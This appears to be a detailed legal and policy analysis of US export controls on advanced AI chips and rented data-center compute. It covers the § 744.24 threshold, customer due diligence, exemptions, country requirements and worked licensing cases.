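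Using a Chinese product is different from giving a Chinese company access to chips. A Thai bank that runs one of DeepSeek's freely downloadable models on rented chips is computing for itself. But a Chinese cloud company that rents chips in Malaysia to serve Malaysian shops receives access to those chips, even though none of the final users is Chinese.

A Chinese company that pays an American or European AI developer to answer millions of questions a day with the developer's own model is harder to classify. The Chinese company does not control the chips and cannot train anything on them. BIS describes its target as data centers that "remotely supply" compute, which suggests that the requirement covers selling computing power, not finished answers. But the chips do run for the customer's benefit, and "indirect access" is broad enough that it could include this arrangement. A developer that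 dedicates more than 12,000,000 TPP to one such customer would be wise to ask BIS whether it needs a license.

Middlemen make the test much harder to apply. Suppose an operator in Johor rents 1,000 H200s to a reseller in Dubai, which rents them out by the hour to users it knows only by e-mail address. The reseller is not a restricted company, but its users may be, and access through a reseller is indirect access. According to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and similar countries to identify their end users. An operator cannot know whether it serves such companies if its largest customer will not tell it who the users are.

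The license requirement also depends on how much computing restricted users get. The 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000, so restricted users would have to take up at least 758 of them to exceed the threshold, if BIS counts those users together. An operator may know that some users are Chinese without knowing that they have three quarters of the chips. If the operator rents the reseller only 700 chips and provides nothing to restricted companies elsewhere, the total cannot exceed 11,082,400 TPP, which is below the threshold, even if every user is restricted. The operator can also write a limit into the contract, for example that the reseller will give restricted companies no more than 700 chips in total and will report the number every month, but this helps little unless the operator can check the reports.

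Arrangements with a middleman were common before the rule and could be very large. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 processors for a data center in Jakarta, and that the user was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The racks have an aggregate TPP of 92,160,000, more than seven times the current threshold. A supplier could not have identified the user from the buyer's name and address alone.

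### What counts as knowledge, and when

The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability. BIS can infer that awareness if a supplier consciously disregards facts it knows or willfully avoids learning others. A supplier does not protect itself by telling its sales staff never to ask about a data center's tenants. BIS calls this self-blinding in its general "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the EAR, and treats it as an aggravating factor in enforcement. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. If a salesperson in Singapore hears over dinner that the new servers are for a firm in Hangzhou, the company may have knowledge even if nobody tells the compliance department.

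Under the same guidance, exporters who see no warning signs ordinarily have no duty to verify what a customer tells them, unless the EAR expressly requires it. The November rule weakens that protection, because BIS writes that data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters "are required" to investigate their customers. Since BIS describes these checks as part of complying with the new control, a company that skips them may not have broken the license requirement if it turns out to have no restricted customers, but if it does have some, it will find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

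Each party in a supply chain is responsible for its own transaction. A server maker in Taiwan may know only that a distributor in Singapore has placed an order, while the distributor knows which data center the order is for and who its main tenant is. If the tenant is restricted and the amount is large enough, the distributor needs a license for its transaction. The server maker needs a license for its own transaction only if it also knows these facts.

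Morrison Foerster reads the rule as depending on what a party knows "at the time of the transaction". Suppose a supplier ships 1,000 H200s to Johor in January, after proper checks, and the operator has only Japanese customers. In June the operator moves all the chips to a Chinese customer. The supplier did not need a license in January, and the later change does not make its shipment unlawful. The operator needs a license in June because a change of use counts as a transfer. The law firm adds that this applies even to a party that took no part in the original sale, such as someone who bought the servers secondhand. Once the supplier hears of the new customer, that knowledge counts for its next shipment. If the operator made the change without a license, General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids the supplier to service or finance the chips while knowing of the violation.

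A customer can also become restricted during a contract. If a Chinese group buys a Singapore startup that rents 1,000 H200s, the startup's ultimate parent changes when the sale closes, even if its use of the chips stays the same. BIS requires a license when a data center "starts providing" significant compute to a restricted company, which seems to cover this situation. An operator that checks ownership only when it signs a contract would miss the change. A clause requiring customers to announce a change of owner in advance would give the operator time to apply for a license.

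### What adequate checks look like

BIS had told companies what to look for in cloud customers well before the November rule. On May 13, 2025, it published guidance on preventing the diversion of advanced chips, with a list of warning signs and recommended checks. Three of the warning signs bear directly on § 744.24:

- The customer refuses to say where its headquarters or its ultimate parent is, or gives incomplete information, as quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement*.
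- A data center does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered.
- A customer that rents out computing infrastructure does not or cannot affirm that its users "are not headquartered in the PRC".

In the last case, the Bureau of Industry and Security added that the customer's own location does not matter. The reseller in Dubai fits this description. But a form that companies copied from the 2025 guidance is now too narrow, because its question covers only users headquartered in the People's Republic of China. The November rule also covers users headquartered in Macau or any other D:5 country, and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in China or one of those places. A reseller could truthfully answer "no" to the old question while renting to a Russian bank or to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Beijing.

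Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025) quotes the law firm Gibson Dunn, which found that BIS had begun to expect more diligence from both cloud providers and the companies that supply them. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) pointed out that the list of warning signs was illustrative, so a company cannot treat it as a complete test. The firm also worried that BIS might punish parties who lacked the required knowledge and had therefore committed no formal violation.

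A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* lists visits to the data center, or audits by independent certified auditors, among the recommended checks. Suppliers should also evaluate whether a data center can run servers with advanced chips that draw more than 10 megawatts. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes most of the measures as consistent with BIS's older guidance but the 10-megawatt figure as new.

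The 10-megawatt figure is a poor guide to the November rule. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP draw less than 1 megawatt. Three GB300 racks also exceed the threshold and need only about 0.4 megawatts. A supplier that scrutinizes only sites above 10 megawatts would overlook data centers with enough power to run chips totaling many times the threshold. A site's power supply is more useful for checking whether an order makes sense. If a customer orders 3,000 H200s for a building with 1 megawatt of power, the servers could draw almost 4 megawatts, so most of the chips are probably meant for somewhere else.

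The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for more specific information about users in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling certain chips to China. Applicants had to show that the recipient would use "rigorous" procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. They also had to list remote users who were located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places. The condition applied to a different kind of license, but the list is a good model for what an operator should demand from a reseller. The operator would have to add the remaining D:5 countries, such as Iraq and Lebanon, and users that are themselves headquartered in any of these places.

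Applied to § 744.24, these documents suggest the following differences between poor and adequate checks:

| What the company has to find out | Poor check | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's headquarters | Billing address or place of incorporation | Company filings and other evidence of where senior managers work, plus a signed statement |
| The ultimate parent | Name of the immediate shareholder | Ownership chart up to the last owner, with voting shares and rights to appoint directors |
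| A reseller's users | Contract clause against "unlawful use" | List of users by headquarters and ultimate parent, with the number of chips each can use and a right to audit |
| The data center's capacity | Sales brochure | Site visit or independent audit, compared with the size of the order |
| Later changes | None after the contract is signed | Duty to report new owners and large new users, and repeated checks |

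The work falls differently on each kind of company. An exporter usually knows the operator but not the operator's customers, so it depends on the operator's answers and on whether they fit the order. The operator has the contracts and can count the chips that each customer may use. Crowell & Moring (2026) had already advised exporters in June, before the new rule, to analyze ultimate beneficial ownership across their whole customer base, wherever the customers do business. (A beneficial owner is the person who really profits from or controls a company, whatever name is on the register.)

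Foundries check a different customer, the company that designed the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries to make in January 2025. Under the November rule, how a foundry can show that a chip is not subject to the strictest controls depends partly on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

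### The suspended Affiliates Rule

Companies that trace ownership for § 744.24 may confuse it with the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025. That rule applies to foreign companies that are at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more companies on certain US restriction lists, and it extends the owners' restrictions to them. The most important of these lists is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, during a truce in the trade dispute with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until January 10, 2027.

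The suspension of the Affiliates Rule does not affect § 744.24. A private company in Hangzhou with no listed owner is a restricted company because of its headquarters, and its subsidiary in Singapore is one because of its parent. The Affiliates Rule would cover neither, even if it were in force. By contrast, suppose two listed companies, one Russian and one Chinese, own 30 and 25 percent of a firm in Dubai, and an Emirati family owns the rest and runs it. The Affiliates Rule, if in force, would cover the firm because the listed companies together own 55 percent. But the firm may not be a restricted company under § 744.24, because it has its headquarters in Dubai and no obvious parent in a D:5 country.

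Section 744.24 covers advanced chips and related items for use in a data center above the threshold, whereas an Entity List restriction applies to a particular company and can cover everything subject to the EAR, down to an ordinary laptop. On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a separate company that Megaspeed owns does not automatically share its listing, although an exporter should treat the connection as a warning sign. If BIS lets the suspension lapse in January, a company would share the listing if Megaspeed owned half of it. An operator already drawing up ownership charts should therefore record exact percentages and check every owner against the lists.

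### The exemption for commercial recommender systems

Under § 744.24, BIS assumes that a license is necessary when a restricted customer's computing exceeds the threshold, unless the computing is for a commercial recommender system. Before November 2026, the purpose of the computing could instead create the need for a license. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes a May 2025 policy statement in which BIS cautioned that sending chips to cloud providers might require a license if the chips supported training AI models for parties headquartered in China or other D:5 countries. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* advised suppliers to treat such training as a warning sign that called for further investigation. The May 2025 policy rested on older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, whereas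 § 744.24 requires no sign of a military purpose.

A recommender system predicts how likely a user is to click on, watch or buy each item, and shows the most promising. BIS exempts these systems because it considers them a lesser threat to national security. The exemption also means that Chinese shopping and video companies don't need a license for a central part of their business abroad.

BIS's reasoning is weaker for disinformation, one of the threats it cites, than for weapons and hacking. A social network's recommender decides which posts people see. When Congress passed a 2024 law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, the government argued, among other things, that China could covertly manipulate the feed. The exemption makes sense if BIS is mainly concerned about general-purpose models, but it does not mean that recommender systems are harmless.

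In its summary, BIS explains 'commercial recommender systems' only by example, as systems "such as those used by online retailers and social media companies". The single quotation marks around the term are BIS's own. In the EAR, they usually mark a term that BIS defines for one provision, while double quotation marks, as around "knowledge", mark a term from the general list of definitions. A company that wants to use the exemption must therefore meet the definition for § 744.24, not just resemble one of the examples.

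Many systems are close to the examples without clearly matching them. An online shop, for instance, also ranks search results, chooses advertisements, detects fraud and runs a customer chatbot. The European Union's Digital Services Act counts the ordering of search results as recommendation, but that definition has no force under US export law. The chatbot is the system most clearly outside the exemption, because it runs on the kind of language model the rule is meant to restrict. A recommender also needs regular training on new clicks and purchases. An exemption that covered only its daily operation would be of little use, but a company should confirm that the definition includes training before relying on the exemption.

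Recommenders have also become technically more similar to other AI models. Older recommenders stored large tables of numbers about users and products and did little arithmetic for each prediction. Many newer ones use transformers, the type of model behind chatbots. In 2025 engineers at Kuaishou, a Beijing video company, described a system called OneRec that generates codes for recommended videos much as a language model generates words. Such a system needs the same chips and much of the same software as a chatbot.

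### Recommendations by day, model training by night

Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H200s in Thailand to recommend products. At night, when few people shop, 1,500 of them sit idle for eight hours. The retailer could use those 12,000 chip-hours a night to train a language model. It could match the 2.788 million chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about 232 nights, if its chips were as well connected as DeepSeek's and it lost no time switching between the two jobs.

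The 1,500 chips have an aggregate TPP of 23,748,000, so the training needs a license if BIS counts the peak. The average over the whole day is 7,916,000, which is below the threshold. The operator might not notice the switch, because only the program changes while the customer, the contract and the chips stay the same.

A company can also mix the two uses openly. If a Chinese customer has 600 H200s for recommendations and 400 for a chatbot, its total is 15,832,000 TPP, of which the chatbot's chips account for 6,332,800. No license is needed if BIS subtracts the exempt computing before applying the threshold. If BIS grants the exemption only when recommendation is the sole use, the whole total counts. Keeping the two groups of chips in separate clusters, with no way for jobs to move between them, would at least let an operator show which chips the exemption is supposed to cover.

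Operators often cannot see what a customer runs. A customer that rents whole servers normally controls the software on them and may encrypt its data, and a commercial operator has promised not to look. The operator can still measure electricity use and network traffic. Answering shoppers produces a load that varies with the time of day and constant traffic with the internet. Training produces a steady, high load, with heavy traffic among the chips and little to the outside. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers could use such data to recognize large-scale training without reading customers' files. These measurements would probably reveal the retailer's night shift if the retailer did nothing to disguise it. They are much less useful for distinguishing the training of a large recommender from that of a language model, because both can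 produce the same steady load.

An operator that needs more certainty has to get it from the customer. It could require a description of the models, the right to inspect job records, and approval for any new program that uses more than a set number of chips. A retailer may resist because its recommender is a trade secret. The Associated Press reports that senators have proposed having the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they do not reach unauthorized places, but tracking would not provide that certainty, because the retailer's chips would stay in Thailand.

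## Other license requirements on the same shipment, with a worked case

Chips for a data center with no Chinese customers can still need a license, because the United States also controls them by destination. Since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a license to send even one H200 to a Malaysian hospital for the hospital's own use, but does not need one to send the same chip to a hospital in Japan. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold in § 744.24 does not apply to these destination-based requirements.

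### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The new requirement for these five countries is in § 742.6 of the EAR, among the regional stability controls. It covers advanced chips and related software and technology, and according to Morrison Foerster, it applies to transactions "to or within" the five countries. A Malaysian operator that sells its used H200s to another Malaysian company therefore needs a license, even though the chips entered the country before the rule existed.

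The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the same reason for all five countries, the risk that goods will be diverted from the destination the exporter declared. It calls this risk "higher-than-normal" in its summary of the rule and "unacceptable" in its list of changes. There is public evidence of diversion for some of the countries. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

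The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five. "Higher-than-normal" is not a measurable standard, so a company planning a data center in the Philippines cannot calculate whether the Philippines will be added. BIS has also said that countries that tolerate evasion could face new license requirements.

Two of Singapore's ministries announced on November 17 that they were studying the details of the rule, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. BIS exempts American companies from the Malaysia requirement and leaves it in place for everyone else, which is nearly the opposite of what Anwar accepted. Malaysia's consent does not affect whether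 an exporter needs a US license.

### The exclusion for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Microsoft and Amazon can therefore keep sending chips to their data centers in Malaysia without a license for the destination. A Japanese company needs that license for a data center in Johor, Malaysia, but not for one in Tokyo.

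The exclusion depends on reports to BIS. Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them, so the duty does not fall on the American company that receives the chips. A sender that fails to report does not qualify for the exclusion and may have made an unlicensed shipment. Before the first delivery, a server maker should therefore agree with its customer on who will supply the information for the reports.

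It may be unclear whether chips are going to an American company when several companies share a site. If Amazon puts its own servers in a Malaysian landlord's building, Amazon receives the chips and the exclusion should apply. If the landlord buys the servers and rents all of them to Amazon, the recipient is Malaysian but the user is American. Morrison Foerster says the exclusion covers American "ultimate consignees or end users", which suggests that an American user could be enough, but BIS's summary refers only to semiconductors "destined to" American companies. Before relying on the exclusion, the landlord's supplier would want BIS to confirm that a tenant counts as an end user.

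A US-owned data center, by contrast, can avoid both license requirements without having American customers. For example, one in Johor can rent 757 H200s to a Chinese company without a license, as long as it has no other restricted customers and the sender files the reports.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The five-country requirement replaces a much broader one. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before the Biden administration ended. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes its central measure, a worldwide license requirement for chips in 3A090.a, computers in 4A090.a and the corresponding .z items. BIS then exempted much of this trade through three new license exceptions:

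- Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) was for companies located and headquartered in a short list of allied countries, such as Japan and Germany. They had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the list without permission.
- Low Processing Performance (LPP) was for small orders, up to a yearly limit for each recipient.
- Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) was for companies that develop, make or store the hardware before it goes to its final user.

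Large orders from most other countries would have needed a license or a special status for the data center, and BIS planned a limit for each country.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). But as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) points out, the announcement was not a formal rescission, so the worldwide license requirement stayed in the EAR for 18 months.

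The November rule removes the worldwide requirement from the regulations, along with what Morrison Foerster calls "a number of license exceptions". The firm names only ACM as kept, so AIA and LPP are probably gone. The loss of AIA matters little, because the allied countries it covered no longer face the worldwide requirement. A small Malaysian buyer loses more, because LPP might have allowed it to receive up to 1,699 H200s a year without a license, and now it needs a license for even one chip.

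BIS has also removed ECCN 4E091, which controlled the weights of some AI models, so sending those weights abroad no longer requires a license under that entry. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help. The entry applied only to the most advanced models whose developers do not publish their weights, and only if training took more than 10^26 operations.

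The Diffusion Rule also used its control on model weights to address rented chips. In the rule, BIS warned cloud providers about helping a company from outside the allied countries train a controlled model. BIS saw "a substantial risk" that the customer would export the weights without a license, which could make the provider an accomplice. The warning therefore depended on the model, whereas § 744.24 depends on the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power. An Indian company that rented chips to train a model with 10^26 operations would have fallen under the 2025 warning but does not fall under § 744.24. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H200s to train a model with 10^25 operations falls under § 744.24 but would not have fallen under the warning.

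ACM is important because Malaysia and Singapore have large electronics industries. Without it, a chip could need a license just to reach a factory in Penang for assembly into a server. As BIS wrote the exception in 2025, the factory must be a private company that no foreign government controls, and the finished products must be for customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Exporters must record what enters and leaves each facility and update the record at least every six months. Companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent cannot use the exception, wherever their factories are. The exception does not cover chips that go into service in a data center.

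### The restored country groups

With the worldwide requirement gone, BIS has restored the older requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) first extended the chip controls to all three groups. D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, such as Kazakhstan, and D:4 contains those that raise missile technology concerns. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are both building very large data centers, have long been in D:4.

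The older requirement did not apply to any country that was also in Group A:5 or A:6, which contain US allies and partners. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6, so a shipment there did not need a license under it. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the three groups that the older requirement covered, with exceptions, as the former scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

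None of the five newly listed countries is in D:1, D:4 or D:5, so BIS had to name them separately. BIS describes the exclusion for American companies as part of the five-country requirement only. An American company therefore cannot use the exclusion to bring chips into Abu Dhabi, though it could use it to bring the same chips into Johor.

The 2023 requirement, which is based on where the recipient is headquartered, applies in addition to all of these. A restricted company therefore needs a license for chips for its own data center in Germany, even though Germany is in none of the listed groups.

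### Data centers in the United States

Section 744.24 applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and installing a server in Virginia and renting it to a customer in Hangzhou is none of these. A Chinese company can therefore rent 10,000 H200s in Virginia without a license under § 744.24, while an operator in Frankfurt needs a license to provide that company with 758.

This is consistent with BIS's 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions on remote computing. The older prohibitions on helping weapons programs and dealing with sanctioned parties still apply to operators inside the United States.

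BIS's wording leaves some doubt about whether the end-use control covers chips that travel abroad before they reach an American data center. BIS writes "overseas data centers" in its summary but data centers "wherever located" in its explanation of the control. Suppose chips go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then to Virginia, where the operator will rent them to a Chinese company. The trip from Taiwan to Mexico is a reexport, and it could need a license because of the Chinese customer if "wherever located" is read literally. The summary and BIS's stated aim both suggest otherwise, but a supplier that knows of such a customer should check the regulation before it ships.

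A similar problem arises if an operator links a site in Virginia with one in Toronto. If each provides 400 H200s to the same Chinese company, the Toronto site alone is within the threshold, but the two together provide 12,665,600 TPP. The definition of linked data centers, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, does not exclude American sites.

Congress could give BIS power over the rental itself. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items over the internet or through cloud services. BIS could then require a license even if no chip moves or changes use abroad, including for rentals in Virginia. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports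 giving BIS this authority, but its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

### Data centers in embargoed countries

The rule applies based on where a data center's customer is headquartered, but some press reports describe it as a restriction on data centers located in countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson, for example, reported in CyberScoop that it limits shipments to "overseas data centers in countries under U.S. arms embargoes". Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its target as remote computing that involves "data centers in third countries". An operator in Frankfurt that relied on these press reports would wrongly conclude that the rule did not concern it.

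The same article says companies with pending chip sales have 90 days to obtain licenses. That period applies to data centers that were already serving restricted companies when BIS published the rule. New shipments have needed a license since November 19, apart from some already on their way.

### A worked case

Suppose a distributor in Taiwan wants to send 1,000 H200s, built into 125 servers, to a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor. The operator has told the distributor that it will rent 800 of the chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou, which will use them to train a language model. Malaysian firms will rent the other 200. The operator has no other chips and no linked sites. The distributor can work through the tests in this order:

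1. **Are the items covered?** Yes. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, far above the limit of 4,800, so the chips are in 3A090.a and the servers in 4A090.a. They are subject to the EAR although they come from Taiwan, because their manufacture depends on American technology.
2. **Is the shipment a regulated transaction?** Yes. It goes from one foreign country to another, so it is a reexport.
3. **Does the destination require a license?** Yes. Malaysia is one of the five countries, and the operator has neither an American headquarters nor an American parent. The distributor needs a license for all 1,000 chips.
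4. **Does the recipient's headquarters require a license?** No, because the operator and its owners are Malaysian. The answer would be different if the Singapore subsidiary bought the servers and only rented space in the building. It would then need a license as the recipient, even for one chip.
5. **Do the data center's customers require a license?** Yes. The 800 chips have an aggregate TPP of 12,665,600, the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China, and training a language model is not exempt. The distributor knows all this, so § 744.24 applies, again to the whole shipment.
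6. **Is anyone involved on a restricted-party list, or is there a prohibited military or weapons use?** The distributor has to check the operator, the subsidiary, its parent and any middlemen. Assume that it finds nothing.
7. **Does a license exception apply?** No. ACM covers manufacturing and storage, not the operation of a data center.

The distributor therefore needs a license for two independent reasons, and its application should disclose both the Malaysian destination and the Chinese customer. In its January 2026 policy on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it reviews license applications for the H200, but the chip still requires a license.

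The next table shows what happens when the facts change. In every row, the distributor still finds nothing under the sixth test.

| Change | License for the destination? | License under § 744.24? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | License needed |
| Operator rents 600 chips to the subsidiary | Yes | No, the total is 9,499,200 TPP | License needed |
| Operator has an American ultimate parent | No, if the distributor files the reports | Yes | License needed |
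| Site is in Japan | No | Yes | License needed |
| 600 chips and an American parent | No, if the distributor files the reports | No | Reports only |
| 600 chips and a site in Japan | No | No | No license needed |

Renting out 600 chips instead of 800 brings the Chinese customer's share below the threshold, but the chips are still going to Malaysia. If the operator later gives the subsidiary another 200, it will then need a license under § 744.24 because it is changing the use of chips it already has.

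If the operator has an American parent, the exclusion removes only the license requirement for Malaysia, because BIS did not extend it to § 744.24. The exclusion also depends on who owns the operator, so if the American parent sold the servers to a Malaysian company a year later, that transfer within Malaysia would need its own license.

The operator's Malaysian ownership does not matter in Japan, because Japan is not on any of the destination lists and Malaysia is not a D:5 country. With 600 chips rented to the subsidiary, the distributor could send all 1,000 to Osaka without a license. But later moving the servers from Osaka to Johor would be a reexport to Malaysia and would require a license before they left Japan.

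## Getting a license for new shipments and for services already running

The distributor in Taiwan has to apply for the license, because BIS places the duty on whoever carries out the regulated transaction. If the chips are already in the data center when a Chinese company becomes a large customer, someone on the data center's side has to apply. Operators whose services were already running when the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, although BIS's authority to require a license for those services is open to dispute.

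### Who applies

| Situation | Who applies | When the license must be in hand |
|---|---|---|
| New chips leave the United States | The exporter, which must be in the United States | Before shipment |
| New chips go from one foreign country to another | The reexporter, which can be a foreign company | Before shipment |
| Installed chips go into service for a restricted company | The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer | Before the service exceeds the threshold |
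| A service above the threshold began before the rule's publication | The data center | By February 17, 2027 |

Companies could disagree about who must apply under the third row, because the Bureau of Industry and Security puts the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer", which may be three different firms. Suppose a Japanese leasing company owns 1,000 H200s in Johor, a Malaysian operator runs them, and a reseller in Dubai rents them and passes 800 on to a Chinese customer. The reseller seems to be the party making the transfer, because it chose the customer. But the operator gives the customer access, and the leasing company's chips are at risk. Their contracts should name the applicant, and the other two firms should see the license before the service starts.

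An operator usually has some time between signing a contract and starting the service. If it signs with a Chinese customer in March for a service that begins in June, it can make the contract conditional on a license and apply for the license before June. It would not have that time if a customer already renting 700 H200s asked for 100 more by the end of the week.

### What the application has to show

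Applicants file through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system. BIS can't charge for license applications under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the EAR. The standard form has fields for the buyer, the "ultimate consignee" (who takes delivery), the end user, the ECCN, the quantity, the value and the intended use.

Rented computing fits this form awkwardly. In the Johor case, the ultimate consignee is the Malaysian operator, and the Chinese company's subsidiary never takes delivery of anything. An application that named only the operator would omit the very fact that makes a license necessary under § 744.24. To let BIS judge the case, the distributor would have to explain at least the following:

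- the aggregate TPP of the order and the subsidiary's share of it
- the subsidiary's headquarters and ultimate parent
- the size and purpose of the language model it will train
- any linked sites, and who will use the remaining chips
- how the operator will hold the subsidiary to its 800 chips and keep out users that the EAR bars

The operator or its customer holds most of this information, so the distributor's application can be only as accurate as what they provide. The distributor also has to request the right quantity, because a BIS license covers only the quantity and parties listed on it. If the subsidiary wants another 200 chips next year, the first license will not cover them.

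### Case-by-case review

BIS says it will review license applications under § 744.24 case by case, but it gives no criteria in its summary of the new control. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption for or against approval. BIS's other review policies include a presumption of denial, under which it refuses a license unless the applicant shows why the case is exceptional, and a presumption of approval, under which it grants one unless it finds a reason not to.

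On paper, this treats renting more leniently than buying. In January 2026, BIS kept a presumption of denial for shipments of advanced chips to restricted companies outside the embargoed countries, according to its notice in the Federal Register. A supplier selling 800 H200s to the Hangzhou company's subsidiary for its own data center in Johor would face that presumption. If the subsidiary instead rents the chips from a Malaysian owner, the supplier gets case-by-case review, although the subsidiary can do the same computing either way. In practice, BIS may not treat the two very differently, since it justifies the new control by arguing that remote access needs to be treated like delivery.

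BIS normally sends applications to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case goes up through a series of interagency committees. Under the EAR, the government must decide within 90 calendar days or refer the application to the President, but time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant or checking a foreign site does not count. Before denying a license, BIS tells the applicant why and gives it 20 days to respond.

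By early December 2026 the rule was about two weeks old, too new for meaningful data on processing times. The average license application took 38 days in fiscal year 2023, but Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS. Applicants may also find it harder to get informal answers. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, describes a Commerce Department that emphasizes enforcement and engages less with industry.

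### The conditions for selling H200s to China

The January 2026 policy on sales to China itself is the best available guide to what BIS might ask for. Besides the TPP limit of 21,000, the policy requires total memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 4,800, and AMD's MI325X, at 6,000, meet the bandwidth limit. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000. BIS mentions no such limits in its summary of § 744.24, so an operator in Frankfurt could at least apply for a license to rent B200s to a company, even though that company would have almost no chance of receiving the chips in Shanghai.

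The policy caps volume as well as performance. The total TPP of a given chip exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If American customers had received 1,000,000 H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. BIS also requires sellers to show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or use factory capacity that would otherwise go to them.

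Other conditions concern what happens after delivery. The applicant must describe the Chinese data center's physical security and customer checks, and confirm that military, intelligence and weapons users will not get remote access. If the data center rents out its chips, the applicant must also verify that the data center will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to any user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. The data center also may not give barred parties remote access to the trained models.

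An independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips perform as described. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may not have a financial interest in any party to the sale, and BIS can revoke its qualification at any time.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so to qualify, a seller must first import it into the United States and pay a 25 percent tariff, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) explains. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The law firm suggests the tariff may be a way to collect that share without breaking the ban on license fees. Section 744.24 also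 covers reexports, so the distributor in Taiwan can apply to ship straight to Johor.

Some of these conditions would carry over to rented chips better than others:

| Condition for sales to China | Possible use in an application under § 744.24 |
|---|---|
| Description of customer checks | Direct, because the operator controls who gets access |
| List of remote users | Direct, but the list must cover every D:5 country and Macau |
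| Limits on passing on trained models | Only through a promise from the customer, which controls its own models |
| Cap of half the American volume | None for a single operator, though BIS could cap each customer's TPP |
| Proof of American supply | Only the chipmaker has the figures |
| Laboratory test in the United States | Impractical for chips that are already installed abroad |

In January, BIS asked sellers to disclose Chinese remote users but did not tell them to exclude all such users, so it was willing to consider licenses for chips that Chinese companies would rent, provided it knew who they were. An applicant under § 744.24 can reasonably offer the same disclosure, but BIS may not treat it the same way.

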